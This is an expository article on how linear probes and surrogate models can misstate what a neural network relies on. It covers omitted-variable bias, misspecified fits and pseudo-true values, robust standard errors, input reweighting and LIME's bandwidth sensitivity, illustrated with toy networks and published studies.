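# When linear probes and simple surrogate models misstate what a neural network relies on

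## Linear probes, surrogate models and the claims made from them

Linear probes and surrogate models are two tools for explaining a neural network by fitting something simpler to it. A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, and training adjusts them so that the outputs are right on a set of examples. The function works in stages called layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers from the previous layer, multiplies and adds them using its parameters, applies a simple nonlinear step, and passes on a new list. The list a layer produces for one input is the network's activation, or hidden state, at that layer. In a modern language model, it has thousands of entries, and nobody decided in advance what any of them should represent.

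A neural network has no named variables for the attributes of its input, so a researcher who wants to know whether it uses a particular attribute fits a small model instead. Even when the fit is precise and accurate on new data, the researcher can draw the wrong conclusion from it about what the network uses.

In a toy example, a lender's network scores applicants from their application forms. It gives 40 points for a low income and 60 for a high one, and uses nothing else on the form. The researcher does not know this rule. Half the applicants have a high income, and half live in a postcode called North. Income and postcode are correlated, since 80 percent of high earners live in North, compared with 20 percent of low earners.

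### Training a probe

A linear probe is a linear classifier or regression that predicts a concept from a network's activations. To train one for "lives in North", the researcher labels a set of forms by postcode, runs the network on each form without altering it, and records the activation h at one chosen layer. A fitting procedure, often logistic regression, then finds a list of weights w and a constant b that make the score

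s = w·h + b

high on the forms from North and low on the rest. The product w·h multiplies each entry of the activation by its own weight and adds up the results.

The researcher tests on forms left out of the fitting. Accuracy is the share of these forms whose scores fall on the correct side of a cut-off. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) doesn't depend on a cut-off. It is the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

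Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, compared probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network. They fitted probes along the depth of ResNet-50, an image classifier, to predict what each photograph showed. The probe on the raw pixels got 99 percent of held-out photographs wrong, while the last probe, near the top of the network, got 31 percent wrong. This fall in error shows that information about the photograph is easier for a linear classifier to use in deeper layers, not that they contain more of it, because no layer can add information that the pixels lacked.

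After the first layer, the lender's network keeps only income and discards the North attribute. The best available probe for North therefore just picks out the high earners, yet it still does fairly well, with 80 percent accuracy on held-out forms and an AUROC of 0.80.

### Fitting a surrogate

A surrogate model is a simpler model that researchers fit to a network's outputs, or to part of its computation, and then interpret as an explanation of the network. Usually, researchers choose attributes that a person can understand, record the network's output on a set of inputs, and fit a model that predicts this output from the attributes, whether or not the output is correct.

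A surrogate fitted to a model's output can weight attributes differently from a model fitted to real outcomes. In *Distill-and-Compare*, Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2017) fitted two models of the same kind to data behind a Chicago police risk score, one to predict the score and the other to predict the real outcomes. The data had 16 attributes, of which the police said the score used eight. The surrogate gave no weight to the other eight, which include race and sex. The model of real outcomes did give weight to unused attributes, because they help to predict what happens to people even if the score doesn't use them.

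Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, measures the same gap. The usual measure is R², the share of the variance in a quantity that a fit reproduces. A linear surrogate for a network that predicts medical insurance costs had an R² of 0.92 against the network's predictions but 0.67 against the costs themselves, which was worse than the 0.78 of a linear regression fitted to the costs directly. Eshbaugh takes this as a warning about fidelity, which applies to anyone using the surrogate to learn about insurance costs, but 0.92 is the relevant figure for a question about the network.

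Some surrogates approximate a model only near a single input. The best known is LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?*. LIME makes many altered copies of the input, for instance by deleting words from a text, runs the classifier on each, and fits a linear model to the outputs, giving more weight to copies closer to the original. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged that if the classifier is highly nonlinear even near the input, there may be no faithful linear explanation.

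In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) had several language models choose between pairs of options, such as two drugs graded low, medium or high for efficacy, adherence, safety and durability. Their surrogate, a logistic regression on the four differences in grade, matched 80.4 percent of the held-out choices.

### Slopes, standard errors and the direction of a fit

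With a single attribute x and an output y, least squares picks the straight line with the smallest total squared error. The slope of that line is

slope = covariance(x, y) / variance(x)

where the covariance is the average product of the two quantities' deviations from their means. Suppose the researcher has no income data and regresses the lender's score on postcode alone, with North as 1 and everywhere else as 0. The covariance is 3 and the variance of postcode is 0.25, so the slope is 12. Living in North goes with 12 extra points, from a network that awards no points for living in North.

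The standard error of a slope estimates how much the slope would vary between samples of the same size. For one attribute, it is roughly the spread of the errors around the line, divided by the spread of x and by the square root of the number of cases. With 10,000 applicants, that is 8 / (0.5 × 100), or 0.16. The slope plus or minus 1.96 standard errors gives a 95 percent confidence interval, here from about 11.7 to 12.3. Over many samples, 95 percent of such intervals would contain the slope that unlimited data would give.

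With unlimited data, the regression would give a slope of 12 on postcode, which econometricians call the pseudo-true value of this fit, even though the network does not use postcode. Adding more applicants only narrows the interval around 12. Adding income to the regression fixes the problem, giving a slope of 20 on income and 0 on postcode.

A poor fit might have warned the researcher in this case, since the R² of postcode alone is 0.36. But if 95 percent of high earners and 5 percent of low earners lived in North, the slope would be 18 and the R² would be 0.81, too high to raise concern. Ross and Lo (2026), who fitted surrogates to the investment advice of language models in *One Size Fits None*, treat a high R² as a precondition for interpreting which attributes dominate. This is right, because a low R² is enough to reject a surrogate, but a high R² doesn't show that the network uses the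 surrogate's attributes.

A surrogate regresses the network's output on attributes of the input, whereas a probe works in the opposite direction and regresses a concept label on the network's activations. Swapping the two sides of a regression generally gives a slope that is not the reciprocal of the original. Regressing postcode on the lender's score gives a slope of 0.03 per point, whereas inverting the slope of 12 would give 0.083, because the formula now divides by the variance of the score.

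The larger difference is that surrogates and probes fail in different ways. A surrogate misstates the link between an attribute and the output when its list of attributes leaves out something the network uses, as with income above, or when it assumes the wrong shape for that link. A probe doesn't measure the link, because it is fitted without the network's output. Replacing the weights in every layer above the probed one with random numbers would not change the probe's weights or accuracy. A probe's label can, however, misidentify the information the probe uses, as when a probe labelled "postcode" relies on information about income in the activations.

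### Why people keep the fit simple

People prefer linear fits partly because each attribute or activation entry gets a single weight to read. Fitting a linear classifier is also a convex problem, as Alain and Bengio point out, so the fit cannot get stuck in a poor local solution. Finally, linear readouts are effective across diverse settings, which *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) calls surprising.

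A flexible enough probe could also learn the task itself, in which case its accuracy would reflect the probe's abilities rather than the network's. For example, the pixels of a photograph already determine what it shows, so a flexible enough classifier could learn to recognise the contents directly from them. An experiment by Hewitt and Liang, reviewed in *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), supports this concern. They gave words random labels, which a probe can only memorise, and compared accuracy on those with accuracy on real linguistic labels. The gap tended to be large for linear probes and small for nonlinear ones. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) cites a more extreme result, in which a sufficiently complex mapping can match even a randomly initialised network to whatever algorithm the researcher had in mind.

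Pimentel and colleagues, whom Belinkov also covers, disagree with the preference for simple probes. They argued that the most complex probe gives the best estimate of how much information a representation holds. That is a reasonable argument about total information, but most people want a probe to measure something else, since no representation holds more information than the raw input. Voita and Titov proposed a compromise that penalizes a probe for its complexity. They measured the length of the shortest code that could transmit the labels to someone who already has the activations.

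Poor accuracy from a linear probe is weak evidence that a network lacks the information being probed for, because the label may be wrong or the probe too simple. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from a network trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes for whether a square held a black or a white disc reached only 62 to 75 percent accuracy, while probes for "my disc" against "your disc" reached 99 percent on the same network. The players alternate, so "black" means "mine" on one move and "yours" on the next, and a probe with fixed weights on the "mine" and "yours" features cannot follow the swap. A researcher who had tested only for colour would have concluded that the network had no linear record of the board.

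### Three claims of rising strength

Someone who reports a successful probe may be claiming any of three things:

1. The concept is decodable, meaning that a probe can predict it from the activations.
2. The probe's score tracks this concept and not another one correlated with it.
3. The network relies on the concept, meaning that its output would change if the concept changed and everything else stayed fixed.

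Decodability needs accuracy or AUROC on held-out data, clearly better than guessing. By that standard postcode is decodable from the lender's network.

To show that the score tracks postcode, the researcher has to hold income fixed and see whether the score still separates North from elsewhere. Among high earners alone it does not, and the AUROC falls to 0.5, so the supposed postcode probe is measuring income. The AUROC on the full data was 0.80, but even a perfect AUROC would not have shown that the score tracks postcode. *Decodability Is Not Validity* (Klein, 2026) gives a two-line proof. Let the target T and a nuisance attribute N (one that is distinct from the target but may be correlated with it) each be 0 or 1, and compare the score T with the score T + 0.6N. The second score gives every positive example at least 1 and every negative at most 0.6. Both scores therefore rank all positives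 above all negatives and have an AUROC of 1, but only the second changes when N changes and T does not.

The problem also occurs in real models. Klein trained probes on the language model Qwen2.5-7B to detect whether a restaurant review praised the service, using data in which opinions of the food and the service agreed 90 percent of the time. Several probes had an AUROC statistically equivalent to the best. In these, rewriting only the opinion of the food moved the "service" score by 54 to 83 percent of the distance between good-service and bad-service reviews. The second claim requires evidence of this kind, from comparisons at a fixed value of the target and edits that change only the nuisance. Klein adds that such tests concern what a score tracks in the text and leave open what the model computes with it.

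A network may not rely on a piece of information even when a probe reads it perfectly. Suppose the lender's network copies the postcode through every layer and multiplies it by zero at the last step. A probe for North is right every time, among high earners and low earners alike, but the postcode has no effect on the score. Barez and colleagues describe such information as left over from earlier processing. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) gives a simpler example. The correct answer is 0 or 1, and the network's last internal state equals it exactly. The network then gives answer 0 a score of 0 and answer 1 a score of −2 or −1, depending on that state, and picks the answer with the higher score, which is always 0. A probe of the state is right on every question, including those the network gets wrong. The score for answer 1 depends on the state but the final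 pick does not, so a claim of reliance has to specify which output it is about.

Lee and colleagues make the same distinction between forming a representation and using it. To show use, they ask for an intervention that changes the output in the corresponding way. This is easy with the lender's forms: when the researcher reruns the network on a high earner's form, changing only the postcode leaves the score at 60, while changing only the income lowers it to 40. When the concept is not a field on a form, researchers can intervene on the network's activations.

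A surrogate seems to give better evidence of reliance than a probe, because it is fitted partly to the network's output. How much better depends on the source of the inputs. In records of real people, attributes are correlated, and Tan and colleagues note that a credit model without race as an input can still pick up racial bias through income or education. Ross and Lo avoided much of this problem by inventing 1,000 clients whose age, income and savings had correlations below 0.07. When a researcher sets the attributes independently, fitting a linear surrogate amounts to an experiment on the inputs, and each slope estimates the average effect of changing one attribute. Freedman and Toni also constructed their inputs, but they call their regression an operational reconstruction of the decision and deny that it gives direct access to the ground truth. Their caution is sensible, because varying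 the attributes independently does not guarantee that the model combines them by adding four weighted differences.

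## What a fit estimates when its form is wrong

The regression of the lender's score on postcode alone was misspecified because it left out income. A model is misspecified when its assumed form cannot match the process that produced the data, or cannot link the data to the quantity of interest. The regression's slope still had a definite limit, the pseudo-true value of 12. White (1982), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models*, explained that an estimate from a misspecified model still converges to a limit under broad conditions, which Berk and Huber had studied independently in the 1960s. But the estimate "may or may not be consistent for particular parameters of interest", meaning that it may or may not approach the number the researcher wanted.

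### The limit of a misspecified fit

A fitting procedure picks the parameters with the smallest average loss on the sample. As the sample grows, the average loss of each candidate approaches its average over the whole population of inputs, so the fitted parameters approach those with the smallest population loss, called the pseudo-true value. This happens even if no candidate is right, as long as there is a single best candidate and some technical conditions on smoothness hold.

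For least squares, the pseudo-true value is

β* = argmin over b of E[(Y − b·X)²] = E[XXᵀ]⁻¹ E[XY]

Y is the network's output on an input, and X is the list of the input's attributes, with a 1 at the front so that the fit can include a constant. The list b holds one candidate coefficient per attribute, and b·X is the prediction. E means the average over the population of inputs, and "argmin over b" means the b that minimizes the expression. XXᵀ is a square table of the products of every pair of attributes, and the exponent −1 stands for the matrix inverse, the matrix equivalent of division. With one attribute and a constant, the formula for the slope reduces to covariance divided by variance. Buja, Berk and colleagues (2014) stress in *Models as Approximations, Part I* that β* exists whether or not the true relation is linear. The formula only requires finite variances and attributes that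 don't duplicate one another.

Maximum likelihood chooses the parameters that make the observed data most probable. Its limit is

θ* = argmax over θ of E[log f(Y; θ)] = argmin over θ of E[log g(Y) − log f(Y; θ)]

where f(Y; θ) is the probability (or density) that the model with parameters θ gives to the outcome Y, g(Y) is the true one, and E averages over outcomes drawn from g. The last expression is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the model from the truth. It is zero when the two distributions match and positive otherwise. The two halves of the formula agree because log g(Y) does not depend on θ. For a regression or a probe, f and g are probabilities of the outcome given the inputs to the fit, and the average runs over those too.

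Breheny (2025), in *Likelihood with an incorrect model*, fits a normal distribution to data from a gamma distribution, which has a long right tail. The gamma has mean 4 and variance 4, and the fit converges to a normal with the same mean and variance. The fitted model therefore gives the correct mean despite having the wrong form, but it gives a skewness of zero when the true value is 1.

A logistic probe is a maximum-likelihood fit, so it also estimates θ*, but the condition that a single best candidate exists can fail. With thousands of activation entries and a few hundred labelled examples, some set of weights will usually classify the training data perfectly. Doubling those weights raises the likelihood, however large they already are, so logistic regression has no finite solution. Researchers normally add a penalty on large weights, which gives the fit a definite solution that depends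 partly on the penalty.

### A precise slope on an attribute the network ignores

Suppose a network outputs Y = A, where A is an attribute of the input. The network does not use another attribute, B. Both attributes are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.8. A researcher who has recorded B but not A regresses Y on B using 10,000 inputs.

The covariance of Y and B is 0.8 and the variance of B is 1, so the slope is 0.80. B accounts for 0.8², or 64 percent, of the variance in Y. The remaining variance is 0.36, so the errors have a standard deviation of 0.6. The standard error of the slope is 0.6 / (1 × 100) = 0.006, and the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.788 to 0.812.

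The network's reliance on B is zero, so the estimate is 133 standard errors from the correct value. With a million inputs, the interval would run from 0.7988 to 0.8012, and the estimate would be 1,333 standard errors away. The regression assigns A's effect to B, an error econometricians call omitted-variable bias.

People who study networks should worry about a wrong functional form more than economists do. Economists often have limited data, and Andrews, Chen and Tecchio (2026) observe in *The purpose of an estimator is what it does* that in many economic applications the model's misfit is about as large as the sampling noise. The width of a confidence interval then at least has the same order of magnitude as the total error. Someone with access to a network can often run it on as many inputs as they like, until the sampling noise is negligible and nearly all the remaining error is bias.

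Fitting the wrong shape can bias an estimate just as omitting an attribute can. Armstrong (2025), in *Misspecification in Econometrics*, simulates a study of a treatment that people receive only if some measured quantity exceeds a cutoff. The analyst fits one straight line below the cutoff and another above it, and takes the gap between the lines at the cutoff as the effect of the treatment. The treatment actually does nothing, and the true curve is smooth but bent. Because the straight lines miss the bend, the estimated effect is 0.39, with a standard error of 0.096. Armstrong argues that finding a large effect where none exists is not approximately correct, in response to economists who often defend a wrong model as approximately right.

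### What the sandwich formula repairs

The usual standard error also depends on the model being right. It assumes that the errors around the line have the same spread everywhere. White's alternative drops that assumption:

variance of β̂ ≈ (1/n) · E[XXᵀ]⁻¹ · E[δ²XXᵀ] · E[XXᵀ]⁻¹

Here β̂ is the estimate from n inputs, and δ = Y − β*·X is the error that the best linear fit leaves on an input. The standard error of each coefficient is the square root of the matching diagonal entry of the covariance matrix. People call the formula for this matrix the sandwich formula because it has the same matrix on both sides of another. For one attribute x with mean zero, the variance of the coefficient simplifies to E[δ²x²] / (n · E[x²]²). The usual formula replaces E[δ²x²] with E[δ²] · E[x²], which is wrong if the errors tend to be larger or smaller at extreme values of x.

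The version for maximum likelihood is (1/n) · J⁻¹VJ⁻¹, where J is the average curvature of the log-likelihood at θ* and V is the variance of its slope there from one observation to the next. Geyer (2003) derives it in *5601 Notes*. The total slope is zero at the estimate, so the estimate's distance from θ* is roughly the random slope at θ* divided by the curvature, and dividing a random quantity by J divides its variance by J². When the model is correct, V equals J and the formula reduces to the usual 1/(nJ). White also used this equality to build tests, since a clear difference between V and J is evidence that the model is wrong.

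Standard errors are meaningful for a network even when the same input always produces the same output. Buja and colleagues show that a straight line fitted to a noiseless curve varies from sample to sample, because each sample of inputs lands on different parts of the curve. Suppose a network outputs Y = X³ and X is normal with mean 0 and variance 1. The least-squares slope converges to 3. With 10,000 inputs, the usual formula gives a standard error of 0.024, whereas the sandwich formula gives 0.065. The usual 95 percent interval would contain the pseudo-true value of 3 only about 54 percent of the time.

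The sandwich correction can raise or lower a standard error. Buja and colleagues regressed homelessness in 505 Los Angeles census tracts on income and land use. For the percentage of industrial property, the correction raised the standard error from 0.321 to 0.592, and the coefficient no longer looked clearly different from zero. For median income, it lowered the standard error from 0.187 to 0.108. They got nearly the same figures from a bootstrap, which refits the model on many random resamples of the data and measures how much the coefficients vary. The resampling has to keep each output with its own inputs, because shuffling the leftover errors among the inputs would bring back the assumption that the errors have the same distribution for all inputs.

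Using the sandwich standard error does not change what the fit estimates. In the example with A and B, it is also 0.006, because the errors around the line have the same spread at every value of B. King and Roberts (2015), in *How Robust Standard Errors Expose Methodological Problems They Do Not Fix*, recommend treating a gap between the two kinds of standard error as a warning. If the model is wrong enough to distort the standard errors, they argue, it is very optimistic to assume that everything else is unbiased. This check works well for the cubic network, where the sandwich standard error is 2.6 times the usual one. It misses the problem in the network that ignores B, where there is no gap but the slope is entirely spurious.

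The statistician David Freedman thought the sandwich formula did little good whether the model was nearly right or badly wrong. *On the So-Called “Huber Sandwich Estimator” and “Robust Standard Errors”* (Freedman, 2009) argues that if the model is nearly right, the usual standard errors are nearly right too, and that if it is badly wrong, the formula gives a better variance for parameters that probably mean nothing, except perhaps as descriptions of the data. Breheny quotes Freedman asking why anyone should care about "the variance of an estimator for the wrong parameter". Defenders answer that in large samples the formula does no harm when the model is right and protects against some errors when it is wrong. Breheny finds both arguments strong but prefers fixing the model. For a surrogate or a probe, the sandwich formula or the bootstrap is a sensible default, as long as readers don't treat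 the corrected interval as an interval for reliance.

### Fitting the data and measuring the right quantity

Andrews, Chen and Tecchio distinguish two ways a model can be wrong. A model is *statistically* misspecified if no setting of its parameters reproduces the distribution of the data. It is *econometrically* misspecified if it gets the relation between the data and the quantity of interest wrong. By their definitions, every statistically misspecified model is also econometrically misspecified, but a model can reproduce the distribution perfectly and still be wrong about the quantity of interest. The distinction is not specific to economics, and they suggest "substantive" as another name for the econometric kind.

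The straight line cannot match the cubic network, so that regression is statistically misspecified, and a plot of its errors would show this. The problem with the regression of Y on B is harder to detect. Given B, the output is normally distributed around 0.8 × B with variance 0.36, as the regression assumes. More data, a plot of the errors and a test on held-out inputs would all support the model, because it correctly describes how Y varies with B. The mistake arises only when someone interprets 0.80 as the effect of changing B.

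Probes can fail in the same way. With income coded as 0 or 1, a logistic probe for "lives in North" on the lender's network converges to a weight of 2.77 and a constant of −1.39. These values give the true proportions living in North, 80 percent of high earners and 20 percent of low earners. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between those proportions and the probe's probabilities is zero, so no other probe on these activations could give better probabilities. The probe is still measuring income, however.

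Even statistical misspecification can escape notice. Buja and colleagues cite a result by Mammen that implies that in a regression with many attributes, the residuals tend to look the way the model assumes, whatever the true errors are like. Residuals that look right are therefore weak evidence that a surrogate with dozens of attributes has the right form.

### The choice of fit sets the target

When a model is statistically correct, different reasonable ways of fitting it converge to the same answer as data grows and differ only in how noisy they are. Andrews, Chen and Tecchio explain that under statistical misspecification they generally converge to different answers. Ordinary least squares on the cubic network gives a slope of 3. Weighting each input by exp(−x²/2), so that inputs near zero count more, much as LIME does around a single input, gives a slope that converges to 1.5. More data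 will not bring the two slopes together, because they estimate different quantities. Anyone who reports one of them should explain why its weighting suits their question.

The freedom to choose also lets researchers pick the result they want. Andrews, Chen and Tecchio study this in models that give more equations than unknowns. For example, a researcher might assume that one coefficient holds across four datasets. Each dataset then supplies an equation for it, called a moment condition. If the four equations disagree, the estimate is a compromise that depends on the weight each one gets. The J-statistic measures the disagreement that remains under the best compromise, relative to sampling noise.

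Andrews, Chen and Tecchio prove that J also measures how far someone can push the estimate by changing the weights. Someone willing to accept 10 percent more variance than the most efficient estimate has can move the estimate by up to about 0.32 × √J standard errors in either direction. If √J is above 1.96, someone free to choose any weights can reject any hypothesis at the 5 percent level. These are large-sample results for models whose misfit is about as large as the sampling noise. Of 22 papers with such models in the *American Economic Review* from 2020 to 2024, only three reported the J-statistic or a test based on it. Of the six papers for which J could be obtained, three had a √J above 1.96.

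### Whether to believe the pseudo-true value

One could defend pseudo-true values by arguing that a reasonable person with unlimited data should end up believing them. Andrews, Barnhard and Carlson (2026), in *True and Pseudo-True Parameters*, worked out when this happens. They imagine someone who knows the distribution of the data exactly and is uncertain only about how wrong the model is. The model has k equations for p unknown parameters, with k larger than p. At the true parameter values, the equations are off by unknown amounts. The pseudo-true value minimizes the weighted sum of the equations' squared errors, and J is now that minimum, with no sampling noise.

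The person starts with a prior, a set of beliefs about how large the misses are likely to be. Andrews, Barnhard and Carlson consider priors under which misses in every direction are equally likely, once the weights have put the equations on a common scale. Beliefs concentrate on the pseudo-true value if the prior makes the expected size of the misses vanishingly small and gives extremely little probability to large ones. This happens even when J is large and the equations plainly contradict each other, because such a person keeps assuming that the model is only as wrong as it has to be.

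That conclusion is fragile. Suppose the person gives even a one-in-a-million probability to a different prior that allows misses of any size. If J is above zero, the concentration disappears, and in the limit the person's beliefs depend only on the alternative prior. This happens because the misses in the data are so improbable under "hardly any misspecification" that the alternative's better explanation of them outweighs its low starting probability. Concentration can also fail without a second prior, if the original one has heavier tails. Andrews, Barnhard and Carlson conclude that pseudo-true values are relevant to decisions only in special cases.

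They offer an interval instead:

pseudo-true value ± t · √(J / (k − p)) · σ

Here t is the critical value of Student's t distribution with k − p degrees of freedom, and σ is larger when the equations respond only weakly to the parameter. The interval widens as the equations disagree more. Across all the priors they consider, a 95 percent interval of this kind contains the true value 95 percent of the time on average, however wrong the model is. The guarantee holds before anyone sees the data, not separately for each dataset.

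Andrews, Barnhard and Carlson write about economic models, so applying their interval to probes is an inference. The natural counterpart is one probe direction estimated on several datasets. Suppose each of k datasets gives one estimate of a number, such as the probe's weight on a particular activation entry, and all count equally. The formula then becomes the ordinary t-interval across datasets, which is the mean plus or minus t times the standard deviation of the estimates divided by √k.

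Suppose a network's activation contains only A, and a researcher fits a least-squares probe for B on four datasets. If A and B each have variance 1, the probe's weight on A equals their correlation. If that correlation is 0.8, 0.4, 0 and −0.4 in the four datasets, the mean weight is 0.2, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.62 to 1.02. The wide interval correctly suggests that this activation has no stable relation to B. The standard errors within each dataset would not reveal this instability, since they would be around 0.01 with 10,000 inputs.

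But if the correlation is 0.8 in all four datasets, the four weights agree, J is close to zero and the interval around 0.80 becomes very narrow. Disagreement can only reveal errors that differ between datasets, so four datasets with deliberately different correlations are more useful than forty similar ones. The guarantee also assumes that misses are equally likely in every direction. Datasets written from the same template or collected from the same source will often violate that assumption because they share an error.

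A researcher who has no such variety can put a limit on the bias instead. Armstrong's review concentrates on this approach, in which the researcher enlarges the model until it is defensible, calculates the largest bias the enlarged model allows, and widens the confidence interval by that amount on each side. In the regression of Y on B, the researcher might allow for one unrecorded attribute with an effect of at most 1 and a correlation with B of at most 0.9. The bias is then at most 0.9, and the interval becomes −0.11 to 1.71, which includes the true value of zero. If the researcher limited the correlation to 0.5, the interval would be 0.29 to 1.31, which excludes zero. The researcher cannot determine the right limit from the data and has to defend the choice on other grounds.

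### When the pseudo-true value is the right number

The pseudo-true value is the right quantity when the question is about the best simple description of a network's behaviour. Applicants from North do score 12 points more on average than applicants from elsewhere, and a regulator worried about unequal outcomes between districts wants that figure, however the network produces the scores. Likewise, 0.80 is the right slope for predicting the output when only B is available. Buja and colleagues defend this reading in general. They treat a regression slope as a property of the population, like a mean, rather than a parameter of the process that generated the data. On this view, one can report a slope and a valid standard error without assuming that the true relationship is linear.

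A slope can also summarise effects, under stronger conditions. Andrews, Chen and Tecchio cite a result by Yitzhaki that the least-squares slope on a continuous attribute is a weighted average of the slopes along the true curve, with non-negative weights. If the attribute varies independently of everything else the network responds to, those slopes are causal effects. For the cubic network with normal inputs, the slope of 3 equals the average effect, per unit, of a small change in X. With inputs spread evenly between −1 and 1, least squares gives 0.6 while the unweighted average effect is 1, because the weights are largest in the middle of the range, where the curve is flattest.

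Armstrong notes that the weighted-average reading still requires part of the regression model to be right when the regression includes several attributes. Either the other attributes must enter the output in the form the regression assumes, or the attribute of interest must depend on them in that form. Setting the attribute of interest at random meets the second condition. In the example with A and B, setting B at random would bring its correlation with A to zero, and the slope on B would converge to zero.

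## Choosing the inputs for a surrogate and checking it beyond them

Setting an attribute at random removes its correlation with everything else, but the researcher still has to choose which values to draw. If the surrogate's functional form doesn't match the network's, the fitted slope depends on that choice.

### One network, three slopes

Suppose a network takes a single number x and outputs x². If a researcher spreads the inputs evenly between a and b, the least-squares line has a slope of a + b:

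| Range of inputs | Slope | R² |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 1 | 0.94 |
| 1 to 2 | 3 | 0.99 |
| −1 to 1 | 0 | 0 |

Each slope is the correct pseudo-true value for its own set of inputs. On the last range, the surrogate gives x a coefficient of zero, even though x is the only input the network uses, because the output falls on the left half and rises on the right half, and the two trends cancel.

An R² of zero would make most people suspicious, but a second attribute can hide the problem. Suppose the network outputs x² + 3z, and the researcher draws x and z independently from −1 to 1. The regression has an R² of 0.97, with a slope of 3 for z and 0 for x. The zero slope makes x look irrelevant, although moving x from 0 to 1 raises the output by 1. If x and z were correlated, the slope for z could also include part of the nonlinear effect of x.

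Buja and colleagues prove that least-squares slopes depend on the distribution of the inputs if and only if the true relation is nonlinear. They also warn that a narrow range of inputs can hide the nonlinearity. On inputs from 1 to 1.1, a line fits the x² network with an R² of 0.9998. At x = 3, the same line predicts 5.2, while the network outputs 9.

A linear fit's dependence on its inputs can look like a difference between groups. *Assumption Lean Regression* (Berk, Buja and colleagues, 2018) describes a hypothetical study in which income rises with education along the same curve for women and men, but women and men have different levels of education. An analyst who fits a straight line to each group will find different slopes and may conclude that gender changes the return to education. Similarly, two trials of the same education subsidy could find different effects on income because people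 in one place started with more education.

An auditor could make this mistake too. If x lies between 0 and 1 for one group and between 1 and 2 for another, linear fits to the x² network have slopes of 1 and 3. The auditor might report that the network treats the groups differently, when it applies the same rule to everyone and has no information about the group.

A plot would show how two samples differ in a single attribute, but with dozens of attributes, the samples can have the same average and range for each one and still contain different combinations of values. Buja and colleagues consider the resulting differences in slopes virtually impossible to diagnose from summaries of each attribute alone.

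### Refitting under different weights

Buja, Berk and colleagues (2016), in *Models as Approximations — Part II*, turn this dependence into a definition of misspecification. They call a fitted quantity, such as a slope, well-specified for a given relation between inputs and output if it has the same value under every distribution of the inputs. In symbols, the condition is

θ[P(Y|X), P(X)] = θ[P(Y|X), P′(X)]

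where θ is the fitted quantity, P(Y|X) is the relation, and P(X) and P′(X) are any two distributions of the inputs. If the condition fails, θ is misspecified. The definition excludes distributions for which the fit has no unique answer, such as one in which two attributes are always equal.

This definition applies to one quantity at a time. A slope can be well-specified even if the errors are larger for some inputs than for others, because uneven errors don't change the slope of a linear relation. The slope on one attribute can also be well-specified for one network and misspecified for another.

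A researcher can test whether a coefficient is well specified by giving the existing inputs new weights that depend only on their attributes, refitting the surrogate, and seeing whether the coefficient changes. The new weights change the distribution of the inputs but not the relation between attributes and output, so a well-specified coefficient should change only through sampling noise. Buja and colleagues use bell-shaped weights centred on one value of the attribute, with a width of one standard deviation. They refit with the centre at each of the nine deciles, the values that divide the data into tenths, and plot the coefficient against the centre with bootstrap intervals.

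For the x² network with normally distributed inputs of mean 0 and variance 1, the unweighted slope is 0. The reweighted slope equals the centre of the weights, so the check reveals the curve that the unweighted slope misses, with slopes rising from −1.28 at the lowest decile to 1.28 at the highest.

Buja and colleagues applied reweighting to the Los Angeles homelessness data. In the ordinary regression, the coefficient on the percentage of minority residents was 0.123 with a sandwich standard error of 0.164, so the percentage seemed to have little relation to homelessness. Under reweighting, the coefficient was negative where the percentage was low and positive where it was high. The coefficient on industrial property was the most stable. They remark that nearly all models are misspecified, so how a model is misspecified is more interesting than whether it is.

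If reweighting the inputs moves a coefficient by more than sampling noise, the surrogate is misspecified. A stable coefficient can still mislead, because this check can miss an omitted attribute even though it detects a wrong shape. The earlier network outputs A and ignores the correlated attribute B, but its average output is 0.8 × B at every value of B. A surrogate fitted to B alone therefore keeps a slope of 0.80 when the inputs are reweighted by B.

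Buja and colleagues would not call this slope biased. They reject the idea of omitted-variable bias for observed associations and regard regressions with more or fewer attributes as different descriptions, none of them "true". This position is consistent for describing records, but it doesn't work for reliance, because what a network relies on does not depend on which attributes the researcher recorded.

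Reweighting also cannot add values that are missing from the sample. A researcher who can run the network should therefore draw new inputs from other ranges too, including inputs that combine the attributes in unusual ways.

### LIME and the size of the neighbourhood

LIME explains what a network does near one input, so its user has to decide what counts as near. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Explaining the Explainer*, analysed a version for tables of numbers, which works like this:

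1. Divide the range of each attribute into bins that hold equal shares of the training data. The default is four bins.
2. Make an altered copy of the original input by choosing a random bin for each attribute and drawing a value from within it. Repeat this many times.
3. Run the network on every copy.
4. Recode each copy as a list of ones and zeros, with a 1 for each attribute that falls in the same bin as the original.
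5. Give each copy the weight exp(−d²/(2ν²)), where d is its distance from the original and ν is a number called the bandwidth.
6. Fit a weighted linear regression of the network's outputs on the ones and zeros.

In the versions for text and images, a 1 means that the copy still contains a particular word or patch of the image.

Garreau and von Luxburg derived the values that the coefficients approach when the network is linear and the copies follow a normal distribution. Each coefficient is the network's true slope for that attribute, aⱼ, multiplied by a factor that depends on the bandwidth, the bin and the original input. Their formula for the factor simplifies to a difference between two weighted averages:

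βⱼ = aⱼ × (mean of xⱼ inside the bin − mean of xⱼ outside it)

If the network ignores an attribute, aⱼ is zero, and the coefficient is zero apart from sampling noise. The regression of Y on B did not guarantee this. LIME does for linear networks, because it draws each attribute independently and includes all of them in the fit. Garreau and von Luxburg confirmed this with the function 10x₁ − 10x₂ and eight unused attributes. At a bandwidth of 1, LIME's coefficients were about 11.4 for x₁, about −4.1 for x₂, and close to zero for the other eight.

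The sizes of the coefficients are harder to trust. This function is equally sensitive to x₁ and x₂, but one coefficient is nearly three times as large as the other. When Garreau and von Luxburg changed the bandwidth to 0.53, the coefficient on x₂ became zero, while the one on x₁ did not.

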